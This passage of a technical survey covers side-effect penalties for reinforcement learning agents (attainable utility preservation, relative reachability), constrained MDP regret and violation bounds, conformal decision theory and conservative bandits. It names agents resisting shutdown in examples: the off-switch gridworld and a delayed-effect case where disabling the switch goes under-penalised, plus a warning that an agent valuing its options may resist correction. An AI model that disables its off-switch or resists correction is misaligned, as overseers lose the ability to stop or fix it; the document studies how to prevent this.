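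The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which is the highest discounted reward it could earn under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. It also has a "no-op" action ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. The penalty compares the two:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Penalised reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

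Scale(s) is normally the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Without this scaling, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty. For example, if two auxiliary goals have values of 40 and 60 after a no-op, and 30 and 65 after an action, the unscaled penalty is 10 + 5 = 15 and the scale is 100. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.1 of reward.

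Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so an agent under AUP can always avoid the penalty by idling. In some tasks, the scaling also determines the value of λ above which the agent idles. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent receives 1 − λ for a task worth 1. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

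An agent loses little value by taking a reversible action. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that if two states can reach each other with certainty within k steps, their values under any reward function between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996 and k = 5, this bound is about 5, while an irreversible action can change a value by up to 250. The same reasoning bounds the reward lost to a mistake in terms of an MDP's diameter.

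The choice of comparison matters because other choices reward strange behaviour. An agent penalised for differences from the starting state may stop other people from changing anything. An agent penalised for differences from a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised once for each effect and has no incentive to undo it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same comparison in its side-effect penalty.

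The penalty can still miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250 for that goal. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off is 250. To correct this, the agent needs a model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps.

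### What the convergence result covers

The appendix of *Conservative Agency* proves that an agent can learn the AUP penalty and a policy for it at the same time. The result covers finite MDPs and Q-learning, a method that corrects its estimate of a Q-value a little after each step. It requires the agent to try every action in every state without limit while its choices gradually become greedy, and it requires the corrections to shrink at a suitable rate. The proof has three steps:

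1. Each auxiliary Q-value converges to its true value, by the standard theorem on Q-learning. With n auxiliary goals, if each estimate is within ε/2n of the truth, the penalty is within ε.
2. The scale converges to a positive number, so the ratio of penalty to scale converges, and with it the penalised reward.
3. Q-learning on a reward that converges also converges, so the agent's Q-values for the penalised reward approach the correct ones with probability 1.

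An agent that acts on these values ends up optimal for the penalised reward. The result gives no rate, so it does not bound the penalised regret, and it does not address the gap between the two optimal values.

It also allows any amount of harm during learning. The agent has to take an action to learn how heavily to penalise it, so it runs the fatal risks that Cohen and colleagues described. In a single run through a world with a trap, it cannot keep trying every action in every state, as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore assumes that mistakes are recoverable or that the agent can be reset, though an impact penalty might seem to make those assumptions unnecessary. Turner and colleagues say openly that their aim differs from that of safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training. They are concerned only with what the optimal policy does.

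### Experiments in small grids

They tested AUP in five gridworlds, small maps in which the agent moves one square at a time or does nothing. The agent receives a reward of 1 for its task. If it causes a particular side effect, the experimenters subtract 2 from a score that the agent cannot see. The side effects are:

- pushing a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it;
- bumping into a person;
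- disabling the off-switch;
- returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent drew 30 random auxiliary reward functions and learned their Q-values by acting at random for 4,000 episodes. For another 2,000 episodes, it took a random action 20% of the time and otherwise followed its penalised Q-values. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. Most of the variants then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

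| Agent | Gridworlds failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with a perfect model | none |
| AUP without a model | off-switch |
| AUP that penalises only decreases | off-switch |
| AUP compared with never having acted | vase |
| AUP compared with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

In the crate world, about five random auxiliary functions were enough to make the agent leave the crate accessible. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. If these abilities were unrelated, the agent would need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble the goal of leaving the crate accessible.

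These results show little about how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, because in most of the grids the loss is small. With γ = 0.996, arriving one step later reduces the reward by 0.4%, so a short detour around the crate hardly matters. In the off-switch world, however, the agent cannot both leave the switch alone and reach the goal, so AUP passes by giving up the whole reward, and the experimenters count this as the best outcome. Every episode also begins with the crate, the person and the vase intact, so the agent can cause the same accident repeatedly during its 4,000 random episodes without lasting consequences.

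### Relative reachability

Relative reachability is an earlier measure, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It uses states instead of goals. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the fastest route takes, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

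d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0).

Pushing a box into a corner makes many states unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing it sideways. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, penalises both pushes equally and fails on this task. AUP with one auxiliary reward for being in each state is equivalent to relative reachability, except that it also penalises increases in reachability. Penalising increases matters for the off-switch, because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps more options than it would otherwise have had. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical beyond small grids.

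Their paper illustrates the weight's role with two tasks. An agent that crosses a room should walk around a vase, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose that breaking either has an impact of 0.1, that the detour around the vase reduces reward by 2, and that the omelette earns a reward of 50. The weight then has to be above 20 to protect the vase and below 500 to permit the omelette. This range is wide, but a designer who does not know these values in advance cannot tell where it lies. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Outside the laboratory, a designer usually cannot measure that score.

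Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the three-policy example, where the agent goes from idle to mild. But the first policy to replace idling is always the one with the most reward per unit of impact. If the environment also contained a timid policy with a reward of 0.05 and an impact of 0.001, the agent would choose it as soon as λ fell below 50, and a designer who stopped there would lose 0.95 reward per step.

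### Experiments at a larger scale

SafeLife is a video game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and a hidden score measures how much it disturbs green cells that the reward ignores. Turner and colleagues (2020) compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the same reward without a penalty. AUP's single auxiliary reward function came from a neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number.

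AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO in all four tasks. In one with randomly appearing cells, it earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of the side effects. In another, it earned similar reward but reduced side effects by only a quarter. In a third, which had more green cells to avoid, it caused 63% of PPO's side effects but earned less reward.

The penalised agent could earn more reward, even though πₚ never has a higher average reward than π₀, because neither agent had found its optimal policy after five or six million steps. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour and made it learn faster. This advantage could disappear with more training, but the gap between the optimal policies would remain.

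A heavy penalty also held the agent back. The agent became more conservative when the final value of λ was 0.5, and it stopped moving altogether as the experimenters raised λ further, towards 5. (This version of AUP averages the penalty without dividing by the scale, so its weights are not comparable with the 0.67 of the earlier experiments.) The penalty did not influence training for the first 1.1 million steps, while the agent explored and learned the auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues warn that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

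Recent work uses the same form of objective and meets the same difficulty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises an outcome minus β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action, so the bound and decomposition above apply with β in place of λ. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case, which it calls the "inaction trap", where training used a penalty but no outcome reward and the success rate fell to zero in every run. Its remedy is to keep the outcome reward as the main signal. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They adjust the weight during use instead of fixing it.

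### When the stated reward is wrong

Regret on the original reward is a fair measure of how much an impact penalty hurts performance only if that reward is correct. Defenders of impact penalties argue that it usually isn't. *Conservative Agency* describes design as a repeated game in which the designer states a reward, sees what the agent does and corrects the reward. The aim is low regret on the correct reward over the whole game, and losing some of the stated reward may be a good way to achieve this.

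The condition under which it is a good way follows from a short calculation. Let the intended value of a policy be U(π) = J(π) − H(π), where H is the harm per step that the stated reward leaves out. Once both agents have finished learning, the penalty changes the intended value by

U(πₚ) − U(π₀) = [H(π₀) − H(πₚ)] − [J(π₀) − J(πₚ)].

The penalty therefore lowers intended regret exactly when the harm it avoids is greater than the stated reward it gives up. Suppose that harm is proportional to measured impact, H = wC. The stated reward given up is at most λ[C(π₀) − C(πₚ)], so the improvement is at least

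(w − λ)[C(π₀) − C(πₚ)].

The penalised policy never has more impact than the unpenalised one, so a penalty weight λ of at most w cannot make the result worse. If λ equals w, the penalised reward is the intended reward, so the agent's intended regret equals its penalised regret, which learning can make sublinear.

With w = 1, the bold, mild and idle policies have intended values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0. An agent without a penalty has an intended regret of 0.3 per step, or 3,000 over 10,000 steps. Any λ between 0.25 and 9 reduces this to zero, so the designer can overestimate w by a factor of eight without adding regret. But if λ is above 9, the agent idles and its intended regret is 8,000, more than with no penalty. If w is only 0.1, bold is the best policy, with an intended value of 0.95, and a λ between 0.25 and 9 gives an intended regret of 600 over 10,000 steps.

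This assumes that the impact measure tracks the harm. Suppose the mild policy has the lower measured impact but causes harm of 0.5 per step, while the bold policy causes 0.2. The intended values are then 0.4 and 0.8, and a penalty that makes the agent choose the mild policy increases the harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives one reason this could happen: the futures that AUP protects are the agent's own options. A robot that reveals a patient's medical records may lose none of its options, so the penalty could be close to zero. Krakovna and colleagues give another example, in which a car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing. An agent that drives the car incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

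### Keeping options open until a correction

The calculation above treats the reward as permanently wrong. If the designer can correct it later, an agent also benefits from keeping its options open. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) studies how much this can achieve, using proportional regret, the share of the range between the worst and best attainable values that a policy loses. A policy's proportional regrets under a reward function and under its negative add up to 1. So if the designer considers both possible and the agent never learns which is correct, every policy loses at least half of that range in the worst case.

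This improves if the designer can correct the agent. If the designer can switch it to the optimal policy after t steps, and it can always return to its starting state within k more steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. With γ = 0.996, t = 10 and k = 5, this is about 6%. If the correction takes 1,000 steps, the bound is 98%, so eventual correction guarantees little for an agent that discounts at this rate. The result also assumes that the designer can replace the agent's policy with any other, which Turner considers unrealistic. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives, every fixed choice can lose everything in the worst case. This is the Heaven-or-Hell problem with the reward unknown instead of the transitions.

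Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) therefore replace the worst case with an average in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent has a probability distribution over possible rewards, and at each step it learns the true one with probability p. They prove that it should maximise the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average future value it has lost compared with doing nothing. The penalty weight therefore depends on how soon the agent is likely to learn the true reward. If this takes 100 steps on average, p is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.0101. When γ = 0.99, the agent can lose at most 100 in future value, so the largest possible penalty equals about one step of full reward.

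This optimal penalty resembles AUP's, except that it gives an agent a bonus for gaining options, whereas AUP would penalize the agent. Turner and colleagues have not proved that AUP solves their problem, and they warn that an agent that values its own options may resist correction.

They tested AUP on the crate and person gridworlds with 1,000 random reward functions, any of which could be the true one. The agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward, then switched to the optimal policy for it. A higher score means lower regret on the true reward, since agents with and without the penalty have the same optimum. In the crate world, AUP outscored the agent without a penalty on 78% of the reward functions, and its average advantage over all of them was 15.6, out of a maximum possible score of 250. In the person world, AUP scored higher on only 49%, and the difference had a median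 of −0.03 and an average of +1.2. The penalty therefore made almost no difference for a typical reward function in that world, and the small average benefit came from a minority of cases in which keeping options open raised the score substantially.

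## Can an adjustable penalty make the cost of caution vanish?

A fixed penalty weight can reduce an agent's reward at every step, however well the agent has learned. An obvious remedy is to change the weight over time, most simply by gradually reducing it.

### A weight that fades

Suppose the weight at step t is λₜ = 1/√t and the agent always follows the best policy for the current weight. It then loses at most λₜC(π₀) of reward at step t, by the bound for a fixed weight, where C(π₀) is the impact of the reward-optimal policy. Ignoring any reward lost in switching between policies, the total loss over T steps is at most 2C(π₀)√T, so regret is sublinear even on the original reward. For the bold policy, whose impact is 0.5, the bound is √T, or 1,000 over a million steps.

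The actual loss is much smaller because the protection ends almost at once. The agent prefers the mild policy to the bold one only while λ is above 0.25. Since λ = 1/√t falls to 0.25 at step 16, the agent follows the bold policy from then on. It loses about 1.6 of reward in total, and its impact over 10,000 steps is about 4,994, compared with 5,000 for an agent without a penalty.

A slower schedule delays this moment. With λₜ = t^(−1/10), the weight reaches 0.25 only at step 4¹⁰, about a million, and the bound on the loss still grows more slowly than T. But during those million steps the agent loses 0.1 per step, as it would with a fixed weight. A higher starting weight also delays it. The schedule 250/√t takes a million steps to reach 0.25 and makes the agent idle for the first 771 of them. No schedule can avoid this trade-off, since regret is sublinear only if the share of time the agent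 avoids the bold policy goes to zero.

A fading penalty makes sense if the danger comes from the agent's ignorance and passes as it learns. It makes less sense for the side effects that impact penalties usually target, such as a crate stuck in a corner, which are as much of a problem at step one million as at step one. Under AUP, a fading penalty would also have the most weight when the agent's estimates of the auxiliary values, and therefore of the penalty, are least accurate.

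### A limit instead of a weight

A constrained MDP (CMDP) lets the designer control impact differently, by setting a limit on a second signal besides the reward, usually called a cost. If the cost is impact and the limit is b, the agent has to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

The penalty weight λ then reappears as a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the limit into a penalty on C(π). For the right λ, the best policy within the limit also maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), which is the penalised value from before plus a constant. The designer chooses b and the agent has to find λ. This is often easier for the designer, since b does not depend on the scale of the reward. If all the rewards double, a fixed λ has half as much effect relative to them, but a learned λ doubles too.

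In the three-policy example, the limit determines the multiplier and the cost of caution as follows.

| Limit b | Best policy within the limit | Reward per step | Loss against bold | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | bold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | half bold, half mild | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | mild | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 to 9 |
| 0.05 | half mild, half idle | 0.45 | 0.55 | 9 |
| 0 | idle | 0 | 1 | 9 or more |

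Researchers who study CMDPs measure regret against the best policy that meets the constraint. If G is the highest average reward of any policy and G_b the highest within the limit, then

regret against the best policy of all = T(G − G_b) + regret against the best policy within the limit.

Learning can make only the last term sublinear. With b = 0.3, the first term is 0.05T, or 50,000 over a million steps, and no algorithm that keeps its average impact within the limit can avoid it. Theorems that prove sublinear regret for a CMDP leave out this loss because they measure regret against the best policy that meets the limit. That comparison is appropriate if the designer really wants impact below b, but misleading if b was a cautious guess.

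### How the agent finds the multiplier

A primal-dual algorithm learns the policy and the multiplier together. After each episode k it compares the impact of its policy πₖ with the limit. If gₖ = C(πₖ) − b is the excess and η is a step size, the update is

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + ηgₖ).

The weight λ rises after an episode above the limit and falls after one below it. To see why this works, suppose the agent already knows its environment, λ starts at 0, and the agent always picks the best policy for the current λ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and excesses between −1 and 1.

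1. Each episode raises λ by at least ηgₖ, so the total excess after K episodes is at most λ/η, where λ is the final weight.
2. The weight cannot climb far. Suppose some policy stays below the limit by a margin γ. Once λ is above 1/γ, the agent prefers this policy to any that exceeds the limit, so λ starts to fall.
3. On the penalised value, πₖ does at least as well as the best policy within the limit, so its reward is lower by at most −λₖgₖ. Squaring the update and summing over episodes shows that these shortfalls add up to at most ηK/2.

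With a step size of η = 1/√K, the regret is at most √K/2 and the total excess is at most about √K/γ. A larger step size would reduce the excess but raise the bound on regret. Slater's condition is that a policy with a margin γ exists, and the bound on the excess grows as γ shrinks.

With b = 0.3 and η = 0.1, an agent in the three-policy example follows the bold policy for 13 episodes, while λ climbs from 0 to 0.26. It then alternates between the mild and bold policies as λ moves between 0.24 and 0.26. Its average impact approaches 0.3 and its average reward approaches 0.95. No fixed λ makes an agent prefer this mixture, which arises here because λ keeps crossing 0.25.

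An agent that doesn't know its environment has to explore as well. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed this case for episodes of H steps that all start from the same state. In each episode, their primal-dual algorithm

- estimates the rewards, impacts and transitions from its data, with an adjustment in favour of actions it has rarely tried;
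- evaluates its current policy on reward and on impact, and combines the two using λ;
- multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its combined value, so that better actions become more likely;
- updates λ using the estimated excess, and keeps it below a cap.

They proved that both the regret and the total excess grow as √K, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the adjustment for rarely tried actions raises their estimated rewards and lowers their estimated impacts. The algorithm therefore treats unfamiliar actions as safer than they may be, and it learns to stay within the limit partly by taking actions that exceed it.

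### When violations cancel

The total excess is a sum of positive and negative numbers, so a mild episode can offset a bold one. In the example with b = 0.3, the agent is bold in 5,006 of 10,000 episodes and mild in the other 4,994. Each bold episode exceeds the limit by 0.2 and each mild one falls 0.2 below it, so the total excess is only 2.4. If only the bold episodes count, the total is about 1,001 and grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

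Hard (or strong) violation sums only the positive excesses, while soft (or weak) violation lets negative ones cancel them. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that hard violation can grow linearly even when soft violation is zero. Regret can also cancel across episodes, because an agent that breaks the constraint may earn more than any policy that respects it, which makes its regret for that episode negative. Strong regret therefore counts only the episodes in which the agent earns less than the comparison policy.

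Whether later caution should be allowed to cancel earlier violations depends on what the constraint is for. If it limits a robot's average use of electricity, using less later makes up for using too much earlier. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the contrary example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may cause irreversible harm that later caution cannot offset.

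Efroni and colleagues could prove only the weaker kind of bound for their primal-dual algorithms. They also proved √K bounds on strong regret and strong violation for algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode. But these programs are large, and with 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per episode, one version has about five million variables. Efroni and colleagues left open whether primal-dual methods, which need less computation, could match these guarantees. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, showed that they can, with a primal-dual method whose strong regret and strong violation both grow as √K. Zuo and colleagues list two earlier primal-dual methods with rates of K^0.93 and K^(6/7). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^(6/7) is about 139,000, while √K is 1,000.

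### The best bounds so far

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) extends these rates to harder problems, where the reward and the constraint can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. It describes each state and action by d features, so its bounds still apply when the number of states is enormous. Both regret and hard violation grow as √K, compared with K^(3/4) for the best earlier algorithm in this setting, and the proof does not need Slater's condition.

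Even this strong guarantee depends on comparing the agent with a policy that meets the constraint in every episode. Yu and his co-authors cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues showing that if the agent is instead compared with the best policy that meets the constraint on average over all episodes, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear.

All these bounds assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies an agent that runs for T steps without resets. Adjusting the multiplier λ is then a technical problem, because each change alters the reward the agent is planning for. The paper avoids this by adding the accumulated excess z to the agent's state and using a fixed rule to set the weight on further impact from z. The weight rises in proportion to z until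 z reaches √T, and then stays at 2/γ. In the three-policy example with b = 0.3, the idle policy provides a margin of γ = 0.3, so over a million steps the weight reaches the critical value of 0.25 when the accumulated excess is 37.5.

They prove that regret and soft violation both grow as √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. In a test of 32,000 steps, both grew sublinearly, while one older algorithm achieved negative regret by letting its violation grow linearly. The proved bound is less useful at realistic scales because it contains the factor S²A√T. With 100 states and 10 actions, that factor alone exceeds T until T is above 10¹⁰, so the bound rules out nothing before then. The agent also has to know the reward and impact of every action in advance, and learns only the transitions. Most importantly, the theorem excludes traps, because it assumes a weakly communicating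 MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

### Tightening the limit

An agent can also reduce violations by aiming below the limit. If the limit is 0.3 and the agent aims for 0.3 − ε, it gives up about λε of reward per episode, which is 0.0025 when λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01. The unused ε from each episode adds up and can offset earlier violations. In the example, 240 such episodes would offset the total excess of 2.4 and lose the agent 0.6 in reward.

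Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, proved that this idea works for agents that run without resets. Their margin shrinks roughly as √(log t / t). If it shrank too fast, it could not offset the violations, and if it shrank too slowly, the agent would lose too much reward. With this schedule, total regret grows as √T, and the cumulative violation is zero in the sense that it does not grow with T. They explain in a footnote that the agent can still break the constraints early on. In the example, the 240 careful episodes bring the total to zero but don't undo what happened in the first 13.

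The margin adds more regret when a surplus in one episode can't cancel a violation in another, because it then has to cover the likely error in every episode separately. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps strong violation nearly constant, but its strong regret over K episodes grows as K^(5/6). Its margin shrinks only as k^(−1/6), where k is the episode number, so after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its initial size. Ignoring constants, the average loss over those million episodes is 0.1 per episode.

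A "nearly constant" violation can also be large. The proof allows the maximum violation during an initial period whose length grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is about two million for five-step episodes. Zuo and colleagues ran experiments on random problems with 20 states and five-step episodes, and multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too conservative. FlexDOME then had almost no violation in any episode, with slightly higher regret than a rival method when the limit was fixed. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover a margin that small.

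The table compares the proved rates, leaving out logarithmic factors and everything that does not depend on K or T.

| Source | Resets | Regret | Total violation | Can violations cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, primal-dual | yes | √K | √K | yes |
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | yes | √K | √K | no |
| Agarwal and colleagues | no | √T | constant | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | yes | √K | √K | no |
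| Zuo and colleagues | yes | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | no |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | no | √T | √T | yes |
| Yu, Wei and Lee | yes | √K | √K | no |

Even zero strong violation allows some harm, because the constraint usually limits the expected total for an episode. A policy that causes an accident in 1% of episodes meets a limit of 0.01 expected accidents per episode, and over 10,000 episodes it will cause about 100 accidents. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit at every step, so that low harm at one step cannot make up for high harm at another, but it still permits violations while the agent explores. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that every policy the agent runs is within the limits, but the agent has to know a strictly safe policy from the start.

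### Adjusting the weight to observed losses

The methods above rely on a model of the environment, or at least on the assumption that it is an MDP. Conformal Decision Theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, introduced, needs neither. After each step, the agent observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a target α for the average loss, and the agent adjusts its weight:

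λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

A larger λ here means a more cautious agent, though most of the paper uses the opposite sign, so a larger λ there means a bolder one. With α = 0.01 and η = 1, an accident raises λ by 0.99 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01. The rule looks almost the same as the multiplier update, but it uses observed losses instead of estimated averages.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The intermediate weights cancel, which leaves

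average loss over T steps = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).

If the weight stays below some fixed value, the last term is at most a constant divided by T, so any excess over α vanishes as T grows. This is an identity, so it holds even if an adversary chooses what happens to the agent.

What remains is to show that the weight cannot grow forever. For this, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the agent's possible decisions are "eventually safe". There must be a weight λ_safe and a number of steps m such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for m steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α. A car at full speed may need several steps to brake, which is why m can be larger than 1. The weight moves by at most η per step, so it can climb past λ_safe + mη only after m steps at or above λ_safe. But over those steps the average loss is at most α, so the weight has not risen overall,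 and it never gets past that point. It follows that

average loss over t steps ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + m]/t,

for t ≥ m, provided that the agent does not start more than η above λ_safe. With λ₁ = 0, λ_safe = 9, η = 0.1 and m = 1, the agent can have at most 91 losses more than the target allows, however long it runs. A bound with such a small constant is unusual in this field. Overman and Bayati carry the guarantee over to penalties like AUP's, so that the weight follows the observed losses and the designer no longer has to guess it.

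### No bound on lost reward

The theorem bounds losses but not reward, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge. Regret can be linear even when the average loss settles exactly at the target. Suppose the impact measure ranks the policies wrongly. The bold policy causes harm of 0.2 per step, the mild one 0.5 and the idle one none, and the target is 0.1. While the agent is bold, its losses are too high, so λ rises to 0.25 and the agent becomes mild. Its losses are now even higher, so λ climbs to 9, where the agent starts to idle. From then on it is mild for one step in five and idle for the other four. Its average harm is 0.1 and its average reward is 0.18. An agent that was bold half the time and idle half the time would cause the same harm and earn 0.5. The difference in total reward is 320,000 after a million steps and keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

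In experiments, the method can work well when losses are frequent and minor. In a simulated factory, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and failed more grasps when the belt moved faster. With a target of 5% failures, the method did as well as a controller that knew the right speed in advance.

The results were more mixed when Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded square, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The robot adjusted how much weight it gave to avoiding people, aiming to keep the nearest person at least two metres away on average. With three of the four step sizes tested, it reached its goal without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that ignored people took 8.6 seconds but was unsafe, and one with a fixed, very cautious weight never reached the goal. With the smallest step size, the robot collided with someone, even though its average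 distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres.

That collision illustrates the main limitation of controlling an average. A target of 1% permits 10,000 losses over a million steps. This may be acceptable for dropped items, but it does not protect against a single irreversible loss. If an accident counts as one loss and the agent carries on, the update counts the accident as one of those 10,000 and gradually lowers the weight λ again. If the agent instead falls into a trap where it suffers losses at any value of λ, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the decisions are eventually safe.

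A designer could try a target of one loss in a million steps. To keep the extra term in the bound from allowing more than one loss, the weight has to start at λ_safe + η, and m has to be 1. Each step without a loss then lowers the weight by a millionth of η, so the weight stays at or above λ_safe for the whole million steps. In the three-policy example, the agent would idle for all of those steps and earn nothing, as it would under a heavy fixed penalty.

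## What does it cost to keep a safe fallback?

An agent trained with the adjustable penalties above breaks the limit while it is learning. If this is unacceptable, the designer can give the agent a safe fallback, such as a policy people have used long enough to know how it performs. The agent then departs from the fallback only as far as is safe, which depends on how bad a mistake can be and whether the fallback still works after one.

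### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to find a better design for its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any moment. They model the current design as one arm of a bandit, the default, with a known average reward μ₀. There are A alternatives with unknown rewards. If rᵢ is the average reward of the arm chosen at step i, the agent has to satisfy

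r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t at every step t.

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the agent has to earn at least 0.45 per step on average. Each default step adds 0.05 to the budget, and each step with an arm that gives no reward subtracts 0.45. So in the worst case, the agent needs nine default steps for every exploratory step. Those ten steps earn 4.5 in total, which is 90% of the 5 that the default would have earned.

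An agent that had to keep to this ratio forever would have linear regret, because it would play the default nine-tenths of the time. But the ratio improves as the agent learns. Playing an arm with a reward of 0.4 takes 0.05 from the budget, while playing one with a reward of 0.6 adds 0.15, three times as much as the default adds. Once the agent has found a good arm, it can build the budget without playing the default.

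Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. For each alternative, it computes an interval that contains the arm's true average reward with high probability. The interval narrows as the agent tries the arm.
2. It selects the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would.
3. It computes what the budget would be after playing this arm if every alternative were only as good as the lower end of its interval.
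4. If that budget is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

The agent is therefore optimistic about which arm to try and pessimistic about whether it can afford to. With high probability it never breaks the constraint, and its regret against the best arm is at most of the order of

√(ATL) + AL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with T. An ordinary bandit algorithm already has the first term, so the second is the price of caution.

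The loss from keeping a default stays small because the agent plays it only a limited number of times. When the agent plays the default for the last time, the budget is too low, so everything saved on default steps, at αμ₀ each, is less than what the alternatives might have used up. An arm that falls short of the best by Δ can use up only an amount of order L/Δ, because the agent drops it after about 4L/Δ² trials. Adding these amounts across the arms and dividing by αμ₀ gives an upper bound on the number of default steps.

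A simpler strategy is to play the default until the budget covers an ordinary algorithm's worst-case regret, then explore freely. That regret is of order √(AT), so the agent needs about √(AT)/(αμ₀) default steps. With αμ₀ = 0.05, the strategy multiplies the regret by about 20 instead of adding a nearly constant term.

Wu and colleagues tested a default with a reward of 0.5, one alternative with a reward of 0.6 and three with a reward of 0.4. With α = 0.1 and 99% confidence, their detailed bound on the regret added by caution is about 28,500 over a million steps and 53,400 over a trillion. The bound on total regret over a million steps is about 34,200, compared with a regret of 100,000 for an agent that never leaves the default. The theorem is informative only for long runs. Over 10,000 steps, the bound on the added regret alone is about 20,200, although always playing the default would lead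 to a regret of only 1,000. In simulations with the same α, the algorithm's average regret eventually approached that of ordinary UCB.

They also proved that, if T is not too small, any algorithm that satisfies the constraint has an expected regret of at least the larger of √(AT)/7.2 and A/(51.5αμ₀) in some bandit problem. This lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only at the last step. No algorithm can therefore avoid regret that grows in proportion to 1/α when α is small. The size of this regret is much less certain, because the second term of the lower bound is only about 1.6 in the example.

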